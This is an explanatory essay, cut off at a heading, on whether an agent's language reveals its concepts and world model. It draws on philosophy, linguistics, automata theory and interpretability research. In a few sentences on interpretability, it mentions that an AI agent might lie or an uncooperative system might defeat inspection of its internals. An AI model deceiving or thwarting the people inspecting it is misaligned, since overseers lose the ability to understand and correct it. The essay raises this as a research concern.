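# Inferring an agent's concepts from its language

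## What does it mean to say that an agent's language mirrors its world model?

Inferring an agent's concepts from its language means using what a person or machine says to work out how it divides up the world and expects the world to behave. People do this constantly. Parents may conclude that a child who calls every four-legged animal "doggie" cannot yet tell dogs from sheep, though the child may see the difference and know only one word for both. Psychologists make the same kind of inference when they use English nouns to list human concepts, as do AI researchers when they question a language model to learn what it knows.

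The strong assumption behind inferring an agent's concepts from its language is that the language and the agent's world model have the same structure, so anyone who has mapped the language can work out the model from it. Weaker assumptions require only that the language preserve some of the model's structure. Testing any of them requires an exact definition of what it means for a language and a world model to share structure.

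### The basic terms

Linguistic behaviour is everything an agent does with language that an observer can record. It includes answers to questions and less deliberate behaviour, such as saying "mug" where another speaker would say "cup", or the written reasoning that some language models produce before answering.

A world model is the set of internal states and relations an agent uses to represent and predict its surroundings. Someone who crosses their own kitchen in the dark without hitting the table relies on one. In AI, the term often emphasizes action. *World Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how those changes depend on what the agent does. Such a model can leave out most of the world as long as it keeps what is useful for prediction and control.

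*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) leave action aside and look for an encoding of the world's current state that some simple function can extract from the network. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room and the world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. They don't count accuracy as proof of a world model, because a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of moves without modelling the game. Likewise, a system could give correct answers about a subject without having a world model of it.

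*Where are the Concepts?*, by Malt, Gennari and colleagues, draws a working definition of "concept" from several decades of psychology: a stable unit of knowledge in long-term memory that stands for a meaningful set of things and serves as an element of more complex thoughts. A person's concept of a chair covers chairs they have never seen and includes the expectation that a chair will hold their weight. Conceptual structure is the set of such categories and the relations among them. For example, an armchair is a kind of chair, a chair is more like a stool than like a lamp, and leaning too far back causes a fall.

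An agent's ontology is the kinds of things its world model treats as existing. One person's ontology may include ghosts while another's doesn't. The *Ontology* entry on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI, gives the example of two English speakers, Alice and Bob, who each group certain objects together as chairs. Their groupings are nearly the same, so Alice can talk to Bob about chairs and predict how he will make sense of a furniture shop.

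A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given some text, it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each layer. It converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, uses those probabilities to choose a token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process. An observer can therefore study both the text the model produces and the hidden states it computes beforehand.

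### Three grades of structural match

Let C be the set of an agent's concepts and E the set of expressions it uses. An isomorphism between them is a bijection f from C to E, meaning that every concept has exactly one expression and every expression belongs to exactly one concept, which also satisfies a condition on relations. For each relation R under consideration among concepts, there is a matching relation S among expressions such that

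R(x, y) holds if and only if S(f(x), f(y)) holds.

R might be "x is a kind of y", and S might be "the agent accepts the sentence 'a (word for x) is a (word for y)'". The agent accepts "a spaniel is a dog" if and only if its concept of a spaniel falls under its concept of a dog.

The condition on relations matters most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* illustrates a bijection by pairing the 26 letters of the alphabet with the numbers 1 to 26. Any scrambled pairing is also a bijection, but only pairing A with 1, B with 2 and so on matches alphabetical order to numerical order. Having as many words as concepts would therefore be very little evidence that an agent's language mirrors its world model.

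Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, states the strong form for human speakers. In this model, a language is a one-to-one mapping between a finite set of concepts and a vocabulary of the same size, together with its inverse. Nissani leaves out synonyms and homonyms as a simplification, but real languages have plenty of both. For example, "sofa" and "couch" are two words for one concept, and "bank" is one word for two concepts. The strong form is therefore literally false of ordinary vocabularies, and its defenders have to mean something looser.

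A homomorphism also preserves relations, so whenever R(x, y) holds, S(f(x), f(y)) holds too, but it is looser than an isomorphism because it can map several concepts to the same expression. Every isomorphism is a homomorphism, but not vice versa.

Suppose an agent has four concepts, dog, wolf, fox and cat, but only three words. It calls both dogs and wolves "gar", foxes "fen" and cats "mip". An observer who studies the vocabulary counts three concepts instead of four. The vocabulary is still a homomorphic image of the concepts for the relation "same family as", because the agent's world model puts dogs, wolves and foxes in one family and cats in another, and in its speech gars and fens belong to one family and mips to another. The vocabulary does not preserve the relation "tamer than". The agent knows that dogs are tamer than wolves, but the corresponding sentence would be "a gar is tamer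 than a gar", which it will never accept. Since a language can preserve one relation and lose another, a claim that it matches the structure of a world model means little without specifying which relations match.

The observer might learn more by listening to phrases. If the agent speaks of "the gar by the fire" and "the gar in the forest", and draws different conclusions about each, the observer has evidence of the fourth concept. The observer couldn't detect it from the vocabulary alone, because an agent with three words might have three concepts, have four, or privately distinguish a dozen breeds. This is a case of underdetermination, in which several conceptual structures fit the same linguistic behaviour. Behaviour does determine the structure in some formal settings (the smallest deterministic finite automaton that recognises a given regular language is unique, up to the names of its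 states), but a list of an agent's words is far from such a setting.

Li and colleagues treat a world model as itself a kind of homomorphic image of whatever generates the agent's data. Information can then be lost both between the world and the model and between the model and the language. If an agent never distinguishes wolves from coyotes in speech, it may lack the distinction or merely lack the word, and we can't tell which from its speech alone.

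The remaining kind of match is second-order isomorphism, which the psychologist Roger Shepard described in 1968 and again, with Susan Chipman, in 1970. The relations among items in one system match the relations among the corresponding items in another, without the items themselves being alike. The sound of "fox" doesn't resemble a fox or anyone's idea of one. But if an agent thinks of foxes as closer to dogs than to cats, and its similarity judgments or patterns of use show the same ordering for the words, then its concepts and words match at second order. In the notation above, with d for distance among concepts and e for distance among expressions, d(x, y) < d(x, z) exactly when e(f(x), f(y)) < e(f(x), f(z)).

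Researchers can measure distances of this kind in people and in networks, which makes the second-order version much easier to test than the others. But the result depends heavily on how they measure distance. English speakers often mention dogs and cats together because both live in houses, so a distance based on shared contexts may put "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "fox", even if the speakers believe dogs are more closely related to foxes.

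### A working assumption in several fields

Few people defend the strong form as a thesis, and researchers mostly adopt it for convenience. According to Malt and colleagues, the prevailing assumption in the study of concepts is that words reveal them. They list prominent psychologists and philosophers who use English nouns such as "hat", "fish" and "robin" to identify concepts. Some of these researchers may intend the nouns only as shorthand. Malt and colleagues answer that the shorthand works only if words largely determine concepts, and that anyone who denies this needs to explain separately what the concepts are.

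A related field in linguistics and philosophy studies the ontology implicit in the use of a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Language Ontology* credits Emmon Bach with first proposing it in 1986. Bach asked, "what sort of things do people talk as if there were?" The "as if" matters because people can talk as if there were things that exist neither in the world nor in their own thinking. The encyclopedia therefore treats the ontology of a language and the ontology in its speakers' cognition as distinct but substantially overlapping.

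Some work on language models starts from the same idea. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) proposes to recover an ontology from the predicates that people sensibly apply to things. People drive cars but not books, yet they buy both, so "buy" points to a type that includes cars and books. They call cars, books and people beautiful, so "beautiful" belongs at a very general level. Nesting the sets of things that these predicates apply to yields a hierarchy of types. The paper traces the approach to the philosopher Fred Sommers, who in 1963 called the hierarchy the tree of language, and connects it with Jerry Hobbs's 1985 suggestion to build a model of the world isomorphic to the way people talk about it. Hobbs has the theorist adopt this isomorphism to make the study of meaning manageable, which is much safer than claiming that a speaker's mind already has the structure.

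### Four claims inside the assumption

An observer can infer an agent's concepts from its words only if all of the following are true, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

- The agent has a determinate conceptual structure.
- Its language preserves that structure.
- The language the observer has seen is a fair sample.
- The observer can interpret it without imposing their own concepts.

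Even a person may not have one determinate ontology. A physicist, for example, can think of a table as furniture at dinner and as mostly empty space at work. A language model may not have a unified world model at all. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, discusses attempts to edit single facts inside a model. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model's text about the tower placed it in Rome, but the model did not mention the tower when prompted about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese did not spread to kinds of cheese. Perhaps the model had no single body of knowledge about Rome for its words to reflect. However, these results come from early models, and the editing method may have changed only one part of a more unified structure. The essay also acknowledges that researchers may have failed to find an existing world model.

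Preservation fails in the case of the gar. It can also fail in the other direction, when a language marks a distinction that its speakers don't make in thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that English treats "pasta" as a mass noun, like "water", while French uses a plural count noun, "pâtes", and it is hard to believe that English and French speakers think of pasta differently. Preservation cannot fail if "concept" means only the knowledge attached to a word, because then, as Malt and colleagues observe, words must reveal concepts. English "bottle" and Spanish "botella" apply to somewhat different sets of objects, so by this definition their speakers have different concepts. Inferring concepts from language is then safe, but it reveals only the meanings of words.

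A sample of an agent's language can be unrepresentative because the agent lies, because its developers trained it to avoid a subject, or because nobody asked about that subject. The kind of utterance matters too. Philosophers who study the ontology implicit in language give no weight to assertions such as "there are things that don't exist", since a speaker could as easily assert the opposite on reflection. They look at what speakers presuppose. For example, English speakers say that a murder happened and a palace existed, not the reverse, which suggests that English separates events from objects. An observer who only asks an agent to list what it believes exists learns the agent's theories about itself, which may differ from the categories it uses.

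Nissani describes an extreme case of failed interpretation, in which two communities live in worlds so different that they share no concepts, yet their vocabularies have the same size and the same statistics of which word follows which context. Because word forms are arbitrary, the two communities could even use the same words. A human from one and an intelligent ant from the other could then listen to the same speech and each follow it fluently in their own terms. This would be an enormous coincidence for two real languages, but the argument depends only on its being possible. An observer who sees an agent point at a spaniel and say "gar", and writes down that "gar" means "dog", makes a milder and less noticeable version of the same mistake by assuming that the agent shares the observer's concept.

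### Why interpretability researchers want the inference

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, are interested in world models partly because they worry about AI systems' goals. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website about artificial general intelligence, starts from the premise that an agent's goals refer to things in its world model. A machine built to maximise the number of paperclips must represent paperclips, and anyone who wants to check or change its goal has to know what that representation refers to. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* claims that full access to an AI system's world model would suffice to align it with human intentions, even if its plans and values stayed hidden, because people could locate the concept they cared about and direct the system towards it. This claim is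 speculative and depends on the system having concepts that people can recognise.

Inspecting a network's internals requires access to the network and a lot of work. Asking it questions is much easier, and is the only option for many systems that outsiders study. If a network's language mirrored its world model, researchers could learn what that model contains from the network's answers, without inspecting its internals.

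*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls the task of working out what ontology an agent has the ontology specification problem. Part of the problem is whether a human concept, such as that of a human being, occurs anywhere in the agent's ontology. Another part is which abstractions the agent uses on a given occasion, such as the sort of physics behind its prediction of a planet's movements. With other people, we solve the problem from the outside, by asking what they believe and deriving an ontology from their answers. With animals, we can only attribute concepts from their behavior, and an owner may never settle whether a dog loves them, or even whether it has a representation of a human being. Interpretability might let us work from the inside, by examining internal representations directly, but the essay cautions that the idea may be incoherent, the engineering may be too hard, or an uncooperative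 system may defeat it.

According to the essay, the outside route requires that the agent be honest, have a language, and roughly share an ontology with the questioner. The last condition is a problem because the questioner must already know much of what the questions are meant to find out. Partial overlap may be enough to start from, since two speakers who agree about chairs and dogs can use that agreement to discuss less familiar subjects. The essay considers advanced systems unlikely to drift far from human concepts of ordinary perceptible things, but very likely to do so in fundamental physics and mathematics, where human concepts have themselves changed repeatedly. A system might also stop believing in a whole class of entities that it once recognised. These are conjectures, but if they are right, conversation works best on ordinary subjects, where an observer has the least to learn.

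The three conditions are also not enough to support the inference. Honesty helps make the sample fair, and a shared ontology helps the observer interpret it, but neither ensures that language preserves conceptual structure. The agent with one word for dogs and wolves has a language, may be perfectly honest, and may share all four concepts with the observer. The observer will still count only three concepts, because two of them share a word.

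## What are the arguments that language reveals concepts, and do they hold?

Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers have argued that language preserves at least part of conceptual structure. They have tried to infer what a speaker takes to exist from the sentences the speaker accepts, and to show that speakers who understand each other cannot have radically different concepts. They have also argued that thoughts have parts like those of sentences, that word meanings are structures in the mind, and that a word can have only a few possible meanings. The main difficulty for all these arguments is that the same speech can fit many different sets of concepts.

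### What a speaker takes to exist

Nouns are a poor guide to what a speaker believes exists, since anyone can use the word "Pegasus" to deny that Pegasus exists. Quine (1948), in *On What There Is*, looks instead at words such as "something", "nothing" and "everything", which logicians represent with variables. A person who accepts that some dogs are white must accept that white dogs exist, but needn't accept that whiteness or doghood exists. A person who accepts that some zoological species are cross-fertile must also accept that species exist, unless they can reword the sentence so that it doesn't refer to species.

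Quine's test applies to sentences in first-order logic, a formal notation whose variables stand for things and never for predicates. Glanzberg (2018) notes in *Quine on Reference and Quantification* that Quine insisted on this restriction in his early work. Suppose a speaker accepts certain sentences, and those sentences, once rewritten in this notation, can be true only if the variables range over things of kind K. By Quine's test, the speaker's picture of the world then includes Ks. For example, the test implies that anyone who accepts that there are prime numbers between 1000 and 1010 takes numbers to exist.

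Most of the trouble comes from rewriting the speaker's sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* uses a 1970 example from David and Stephanie Lewis to describe the options for a speaker who says that there are holes in a piece of cheese but denies that holes exist. The speaker could say "The cheese is perforated", which avoids mentioning holes but gives no way to say that there are seventeen of them. The speaker could instead take "hole" to mean the lining of a hole, which is a piece of cheese. This lets the speaker count holes but causes problems for statements about whether two holes are the same hole.

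In 1958 William Alston posed a dilemma for every such rewriting. If the new sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as the old one, both require the same things to exist, and the speaker is still committed to the existence of holes. If the circumstances differ, we can't learn anything about the old sentence from the new one. Quine's defenders answer that most ordinary sentences don't require anything definite to exist. On their view, a rewriting only has to serve the speaker's purposes, and the speaker takes on its commitments by accepting it. This answer rescues the method but weakens the inference from language to ontology, because the speaker adopts a position when asked for a rewriting, and it may not be the ontology they had when they mentioned the holes.

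Even if we settle a speaker's ontology, we still don't know most of the speaker's concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a theory's ontological commitments, the things that must exist for it to be true, from its ideological commitments, the concepts it can express. The two are largely independent. For example, "There are elephants" requires that there be mammals, because all elephants are mammals, even if the speaker has no concept of a mammal.

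### Whether two speakers can have different concepts

Donald Davidson went further than Quine's test and identified sets of concepts with languages. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he holds that people with different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for organizing experience, must have different languages, and that people whose languages can be translated into each other share a scheme.

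His reason is that interpreting someone's words and attributing beliefs to them depend on each other. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can't tell which from the remark alone. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably conclude that they use the word differently and have made no mistake about the boat.

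Davidson generalizes this into a principle of charity. An interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language must assume that the speaker is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards. The interpreter then matches each sentence to the circumstances in which the speaker accepts it. If nobody can interpret speech without assuming broad agreement, every successful interpretation will find broad agreement. Davidson concludes that we could never have grounds to judge that someone's concepts differ radically from ours.

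But the method produces much of the agreement. The agent in the earlier example says "gar" for both dogs and wolves. An interpreter who has only heard it talk about dogs will translate "gar" as "dog". When the agent calls a wolf "gar", the interpreter may decide that the agent has mistaken the wolf for a dog, or that "gar" covers both animals. Charity gives the interpreter no reason to suspect that the agent has two separate concepts. Davidson concedes that when others think differently from us, no principle or evidence can force us to decide that the difference is in beliefs rather than concepts. He also declines to conclude that all speakers share one scheme, because if the idea of different schemes makes no sense, neither does the idea of a shared one.

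Davidson answers that charity isn't optional, and that an interpreter who satisfies it has done all that anyone can to ensure communication. That may be true of communication, but it is less convincing as a limit on what we can know about concepts. Researchers can examine and alter a neural network's hidden states, and the results might favour one of two interpretations that fit its speech equally well. Charity does deal with one problem from the previous section, because an interpreter who attends to the circumstances of each utterance would soon notice that Nissani's human and ant use the same sentences about different worlds.

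### Structured thoughts and mental meanings

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975), and again with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, that people think in something like a language, an inner code often called Mentalese whose symbols combine as words do. The argument rests on two facts about thought. Thought is productive, meaning that people can think indefinitely many new thoughts with finite brains. It is also systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Both facts make sense if thoughts, like sentences, consist of reusable parts in a definite arrangement.

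Critics replied that a neural network might show the same regularities without containing separate symbols for John, Mary and loving. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that a network might happen to be systematic, whereas a mind that combines reusable symbols has to be. Language models have made this answer less persuasive, because they are neural networks that handle many new sentences without a built-in symbolic code. They may, however, have learned a similar code.

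Even if Fodor is right about thought, public language need not copy the inner code. Suppose the agent that says "gar" has separate Mentalese symbols for dogs and wolves. It can think that a dog is chasing a wolf and that a wolf is chasing a dog, so its thoughts are systematic. But in both cases it says "a gar is chasing a gar". Its sentences also have reusable parts, yet nobody can recover the thought from the sentence. English sentences can be ambiguous too. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different one, and the speaker usually has one meaning in mind.

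Fodor's case for Mentalese requires it to be distinct from public language. He argued that a child can learn what a word means only by forming and testing hypotheses about it, and needs an inner code to form them in. The code must therefore exist before the child learns English.

Ray Jackendoff's conceptual semantics, a theory he developed in the 1980s, connects words to thought more closely by treating their meanings as mental structures. He builds these from categories such as Thing, Event, Place and Path, and functions such as GO, BE and CAUSE. Leaving out the manner of movement, the meaning of "John ran into the room" is roughly

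GO(JOHN, TO(IN(ROOM))).

Jackendoff also uses GO to analyse "the inheritance went to Philip", where ownership changes, and "the light went from green to red", where colour changes. He takes this as evidence that people use the same structures to think about movement, ownership and colour. People can also describe what they see and act on what they hear, so word meanings must connect with perception and action. If word meanings are mental structures that people also use to reason, then a linguist who analyses word meanings is also analysing concepts.

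The weak premise is that the mind reasons with the same structures. If our only evidence that people think of inheritance as a kind of movement is that they say an inheritance "went" to Philip, we have assumed that language reveals thought in order to prove it. The verb might be an old metaphor that no longer affects anyone's reasoning. Jackendoff can answer with evidence from outside language, especially from vision. He also holds that some of what people know about an object lies outside the structures that grammar reflects. He suggests, for example, that people distinguish ducks from geese largely by a mental representation of their shapes. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also means that analyzing sentences would miss much of what people know about geese.

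### How few meanings a word can have

Children need only a handful of examples, and sometimes just one, to learn roughly what a new word means. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, infer that a word can't have very many possible meanings. They describe an agent's world model as a collection of random variables (quantities with uncertain values) and suppose that the agent learns the values of some of them when it hears a word or sentence. Any function of a random variable is also a random variable, so without some restriction a word would have far too many possible meanings to learn from so few examples.

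Suppose a child's view of a scene consists of 1 million bits, and a word could stand for any rule that determines, for each possible scene, whether the word applies. The count then goes as follows.

- The number of possible scenes is N = 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030.
- A rule gives a yes or no for each of the N scenes, so there are 2^N rules.
- Picking out one rule from 2^N takes N bits of information.

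An example that tells the child only whether the word applies to a scene provides at most one bit of information, so the child would need about 10^301,030 examples. Children learn a word from a few, so they can't be considering all the rules equally.

The argument supports the claim that children share strong expectations about word meanings with the people they learn from, but not the stronger claim that the set of possible meanings is small. The set could be immense, provided that children and adults both find the same few meanings likely. Identifying a meaning that starts with probability p takes about log2(1/p) bits, however many unlikely alternatives there are. If a child gives a meaning a probability of one in a thousand before hearing any examples, about ten bits are enough to identify it.

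This conclusion is still useful, but it concerns only the meanings of words. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post points out that people have more concepts than they can communicate, and can communicate more concepts than they have single words for. The argument also restricts machines much less than children. A learner with k yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 2^k rules, which is 32 for five examples and 2^1,000,000,000,000 for a trillion. The larger number is still a tiny fraction of all the rules, but it could include many meanings that no child would consider.

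### Many concepts for the same speech

Quine's best-known objection to inferring concepts from speech comes from *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying a language that no outsider has translated. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist naturally writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" might mean either of these. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same". Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as" and keep the "rabbit part" translation.

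Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still conflict. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. It is stronger than underdetermination, because Quine thought that no fact about the speakers would make one manual right and the other wrong. It also causes trouble for his own test of what a speaker takes to exist, because the observer has to translate a foreign speaker's word for "something" before applying the test. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Quine acknowledges that we inevitably fit an alien pattern to our own when we translate it.

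Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that the alternative translations look much worse once speakers combine words. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", we would expect speakers to use "white gavagai" for the white foot of a brown rabbit. If they use it only when the whole animal is white, the linguist has to translate "white" as "part of a white animal" and make similar adjustments for other words. Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" explains what speakers say much more simply. This is a good answer for a linguist studying other people, who seem to single out whole animals as readily as the linguist does, but it is less reassuring when the speaker is an agent whose habits of thought are unknown.

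In his permutation argument, Hilary Putnam reassigns all the words at once. For example, a world might contain only a cat named Tib, a mat named Rug and a cherry named Pip. The cat is on the mat, and the mat and the cherry are red. Every word's reference then changes, with the mat replacing the cat, the cherry replacing the mat, and the cat replacing the cherry.

| Word | Original reference | New reference |
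|---|---|---|
| "Tib" | the cat | the mat |
| "Rug" | the mat | the cherry |
| "Pip" | the cherry | the cat |
| "is a cat" | the cat | the mat |
| "is red" | the mat and the cherry | the cherry and the cat |
| "is on" | the cat in relation to the mat | the mat in relation to the cherry |

"Tib is on Rug" was true because the cat is on the mat, and it is still true because "is on" now relates the mat to the cherry. "Tib is red" was false because the cat isn't red, and it is still false because the new "is red" doesn't apply to the mat. "Every cat is on something red" also remains true, because "is a cat" now applies only to the mat, the mat bears the new "is on" relation to the cherry, and the new "is red" applies to the cherry.

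Every other sentence in this language also keeps its truth value, even though every name and predicate now has a different reference. This is because an object belongs to a word's original reference exactly when its replacement belongs to the new one, and "every" and "some" still range over the same three objects.

The appendix to Putnam's *Reason, truth and history* (1981) gives a fuller version, which Iseda's *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (1997) illustrates with three words and five objects. Putnam didn't believe that reference is so indeterminate. According to PhilPapers' summary, *The model theoretic argument*, he meant the absurd result to count against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of our theories. But the argument applies equally to an agent's concepts. A complete list of the sentences an agent accepts wouldn't show that "Tib"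 expresses its concept of the cat rather than its concept of the mat.

Davidson's approach is compatible with this because, as *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* explains, it treats links between words and objects as adjustable parts of a theory about whole sentences. But an observer who wants to know which concept goes with which word needs to find out what those links are.

The mathematician Max Newman had raised a similar problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that we know little about the physical world beyond its structure. Suppose E is a set of three expressions with a relation S among them, and C is a set of any three things, such as concepts or pebbles. We can pair each thing in C with a different expression in E, and define a relation R that holds between two things in C exactly when S holds between their expressions. C and E are then isomorphic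 simply because we defined R to make them so. If "the agent's concepts are isomorphic to its language" means only that some relations among the concepts match those among the expressions, it is true whenever there are equally many of each. We learn nothing else about the agent from it unless we restrict which relations count.

### What could narrow the choice?

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, traces the problem to the idea that our words refer to whatever would make our whole theory of the world true. In almost any world, there are countless ways to do that, so something else must constrain reference. Putnam responds that any constraint we propose is just more theory. Suppose a cat is named Tib, and we add the sentence "'Tib' refers to the thing that causes people to say 'Tib'". We can reinterpret "refers" and "causes" along with our other words, and the sentence will still come out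 true. Lewis replies that the constraint is whether the cat actually causes people to say "Tib", not whether a sentence in our theory says it does.

Causal links of this kind rule out the permuted interpretation of the cat, the mat and the cherry. People say "Tib" when the cat comes in, but the mat doesn't prompt them to say it. Resemblance couldn't rule that interpretation out. Putnam points out that a line doesn't represent Winston Churchill just because it looks like him, and that resemblance isn't necessary either, since Churchill's printed name represents him.

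Causal links are less useful for ruling out Quine's alternatives, because a rabbit, its parts and its current stage are all present when someone is prompted to say "gavagai". Causal links also connect words to things rather than to concepts, so two agents might say "gar" in response to exactly the same animals and still think of those animals very differently.

Lewis prefers a constraint based on the things themselves. He thinks groups of things that reflect real similarities in nature are better candidates for what our words refer to. Silver things form a better group than metal things, which form a better group than green things. "Grue" things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, form a worse group than green things, but a far better one than most groups put together at random. We can still refer to strange things if we have reason to, so Lewis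 balances the naturalness of the things against the truth of what people say about them.

By this standard, the permuted language does badly, because "is red" now groups a cherry with a cat. The problem gets worse in a larger world. If "cat" referred to cherries, "purrs" would have to refer to whichever cherries had replaced the purring cats, and those cherries might have nothing else in common. Rabbits also seem a more natural group than undetached rabbit parts, though the difference is smaller.

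An observer can use naturalness to identify an agent's concepts only if those concepts follow the world's natural divisions and the observer knows them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly the claim that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world favours them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes abstraction as mostly a matter of the structure of the world. It is a further claim that evolution or training will select systems whose internal organisation reflects that structure.

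Wentworth and Lorell give a mathematical version for agents that sort data into clusters. Two such agents, Alice and Bob, will form approximately matching clusters if the following conditions hold:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about new data.
- Within a cluster, knowing one feature of an item tells them nothing about its other features.
- They can identify an item's cluster with high confidence without using any one of its features.

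Wentworth and Lorell tried this on a dataset of about 150 iris flowers, with four measurements for each, by running the same clustering program twice from different starting points. The cluster labels from each run contained about 1.57 bits of information. Knowing a flower's label from one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other, below both limits they had calculated (0.37 and 0.44 bits), so a word attached to a cluster would have had almost the same meaning in both runs.

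This is weak evidence about minds in general, since both runs used the same program and the same four measurements. An agent that sorted irises by scent might find different clusters. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their calculation ignores differences in the two models' predictions, and that they haven't explained how agents come to share features.

*… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) suggests that human languages can express every basic type of concept that is natural for modelling our world, even if many individual concepts have no name. This would be false if there were natural types that human minds lack, or if people had types they couldn't put into words. Wentworth doubts the first because evolution should have equipped humans to use the natural types, and the second because people have tried so hard to express their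 thoughts. These are reasonable guesses rather than evidence, and he allows that humans or AI could change the world enough to make new types natural. Even if the hypothesis is true, a language with nouns can still have only one noun for dogs and wolves, so the hypothesis doesn't show an observer which distinctions a particular agent leaves out of its speech.

A more direct answer to Newman's objection is that his construction works because we can choose the relations among the concepts after seeing the relations among the words. If we have to use relations that the agent itself uses, such as which things it treats as similar or what it expects to happen next, they may not match the relations among the words. For example, suppose an agent's language ranks three animals by size. Three concepts form nine ordered pairs, including each concept with itself, so there are 2^9 = 512 possible two-place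 relations among them. Only six of these rank all three concepts, so a relation chosen at random has about a 1.2% chance of having the same structure as the ranking in the language.

Fixing the relations also blocks Putnam's permutation. If "is on" has to keep relating the cat to the mat, we can't replace either one, and the cherry has to stay where it is because no other place is left.

We still need to find out which relations an agent uses. Asking it won't settle this, because its answers can be reinterpreted like everything else it says. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam describes a realist explanation of why language helps people achieve their goals, which is that speakers, rather than their language, mirror the world. If an agent reliably finds the mat when told where it is, the agent probably has some internal relation that corresponds to location. Observers can therefore learn about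 an agent's relations from what it does and, if it is a neural network, from what it does after researchers alter its hidden states.

Some ambiguity will remain if the relations among an agent's concepts are symmetrical. Suppose everything the agent believes about left has an exact counterpart about right. Swapping the two concepts would preserve all the relations, so the relations alone couldn't show which concept goes with the word "left". To find out, an observer would have to tell the agent to turn left and see which way it goes.

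## When does a language fix the world model behind it?

What people say is compatible with many sets of concepts. But for some very simple systems, we can work out exactly which distinctions their language reveals and which it leaves open.

Computer scientists model these systems as deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and reads a sequence of symbols one at a time. When it reads the symbol a in state q, it moves to the state T(q, a), where T is its transition function. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it finishes in one of them. A language here is a set of sequences, and an automaton's language is the set of sequences it accepts.

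Suppose an agent reports on a light switch using only the words "flip", "on" and "off". The light is off at first. The agent can say "flip" at any time, which switches the light. It can say "on" only while the light is on and "off" only while the light is off, and neither word changes the light. So "flip, on, flip, off" is a valid sequence, but "flip, off" isn't. An automaton can check any sequence using two states, one for each condition of the light, plus a reject state that it enters at the first invalid report and never leaves. The rest of the example ignores the reject state.

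### Histories that allow the same continuations

In 1957, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that the language alone determines how many states an automaton needs. Let L be the language, and let x and y be two histories, meaning the sequences of symbols so far. The histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both:

x ~ y if and only if, for every sequence z, xz is in L exactly when yz is in L.

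After "flip, flip", the agent can continue in exactly the same ways as before it has spoken, so those two histories are equivalent. "Flip" is not equivalent to either, because "on" can follow it but not the others.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that a finite automaton can accept L if and only if the histories fall into finitely many classes of this kind, and that the smallest such automaton has exactly one state for each class. To build it, we use the classes as states. From the class containing x, the symbol a leads to the class containing xa. We can pick any history from the class, because if x and y allow the same continuations, then so do xa and ya. This holds because w can follow xa exactly when aw can follow x.

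The minimal automaton for L is unique up to isomorphism, meaning that any other automaton of the same size for L differs only in the names of its states. In this case, an observer can therefore work out a world model from a language. The result depends on the automaton being deterministic. If a symbol can lead to any of several states, the same language may have two or more smallest automata with different structures.

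### Machinery that the language leaves open

A second machine could count flips modulo four, so its count goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. It would allow "off" when the count is even and "on" when it is odd.

| Flips so far | Two-state machine | Counting machine | Valid next reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 0 | "flip", "off" |
| 1 | on | 1 | "flip", "on" |
| 2 | off | 2 | "flip", "off" |
| 3 | on | 3 | "flip", "on" |
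| 4 | off | 0 | "flip", "off" |

The two-state machine and the counting machine accept the same sequences, so nobody could tell them apart from those sequences alone. But only the counting machine distinguishes an untouched switch from one that has been flipped twice. A machine that counted modulo a thousand would also produce the same language.

These machines can differ only in how they split histories that the language treats alike. They can't merge histories that the language separates, because if two histories lead a deterministic machine to the same state, the same continuations must be valid after both. We can therefore turn any machine for L into the minimal one by ignoring unreachable states and merging others, here 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, and this merging is a homomorphism. An observer who knows the whole language can conclude that the speaker distinguishes at least "on" from "off",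 but not that it makes no further distinctions. The agent that says "gar" for both dogs and wolves has a hidden distinction of the same kind.

### Turning the theorem into a test

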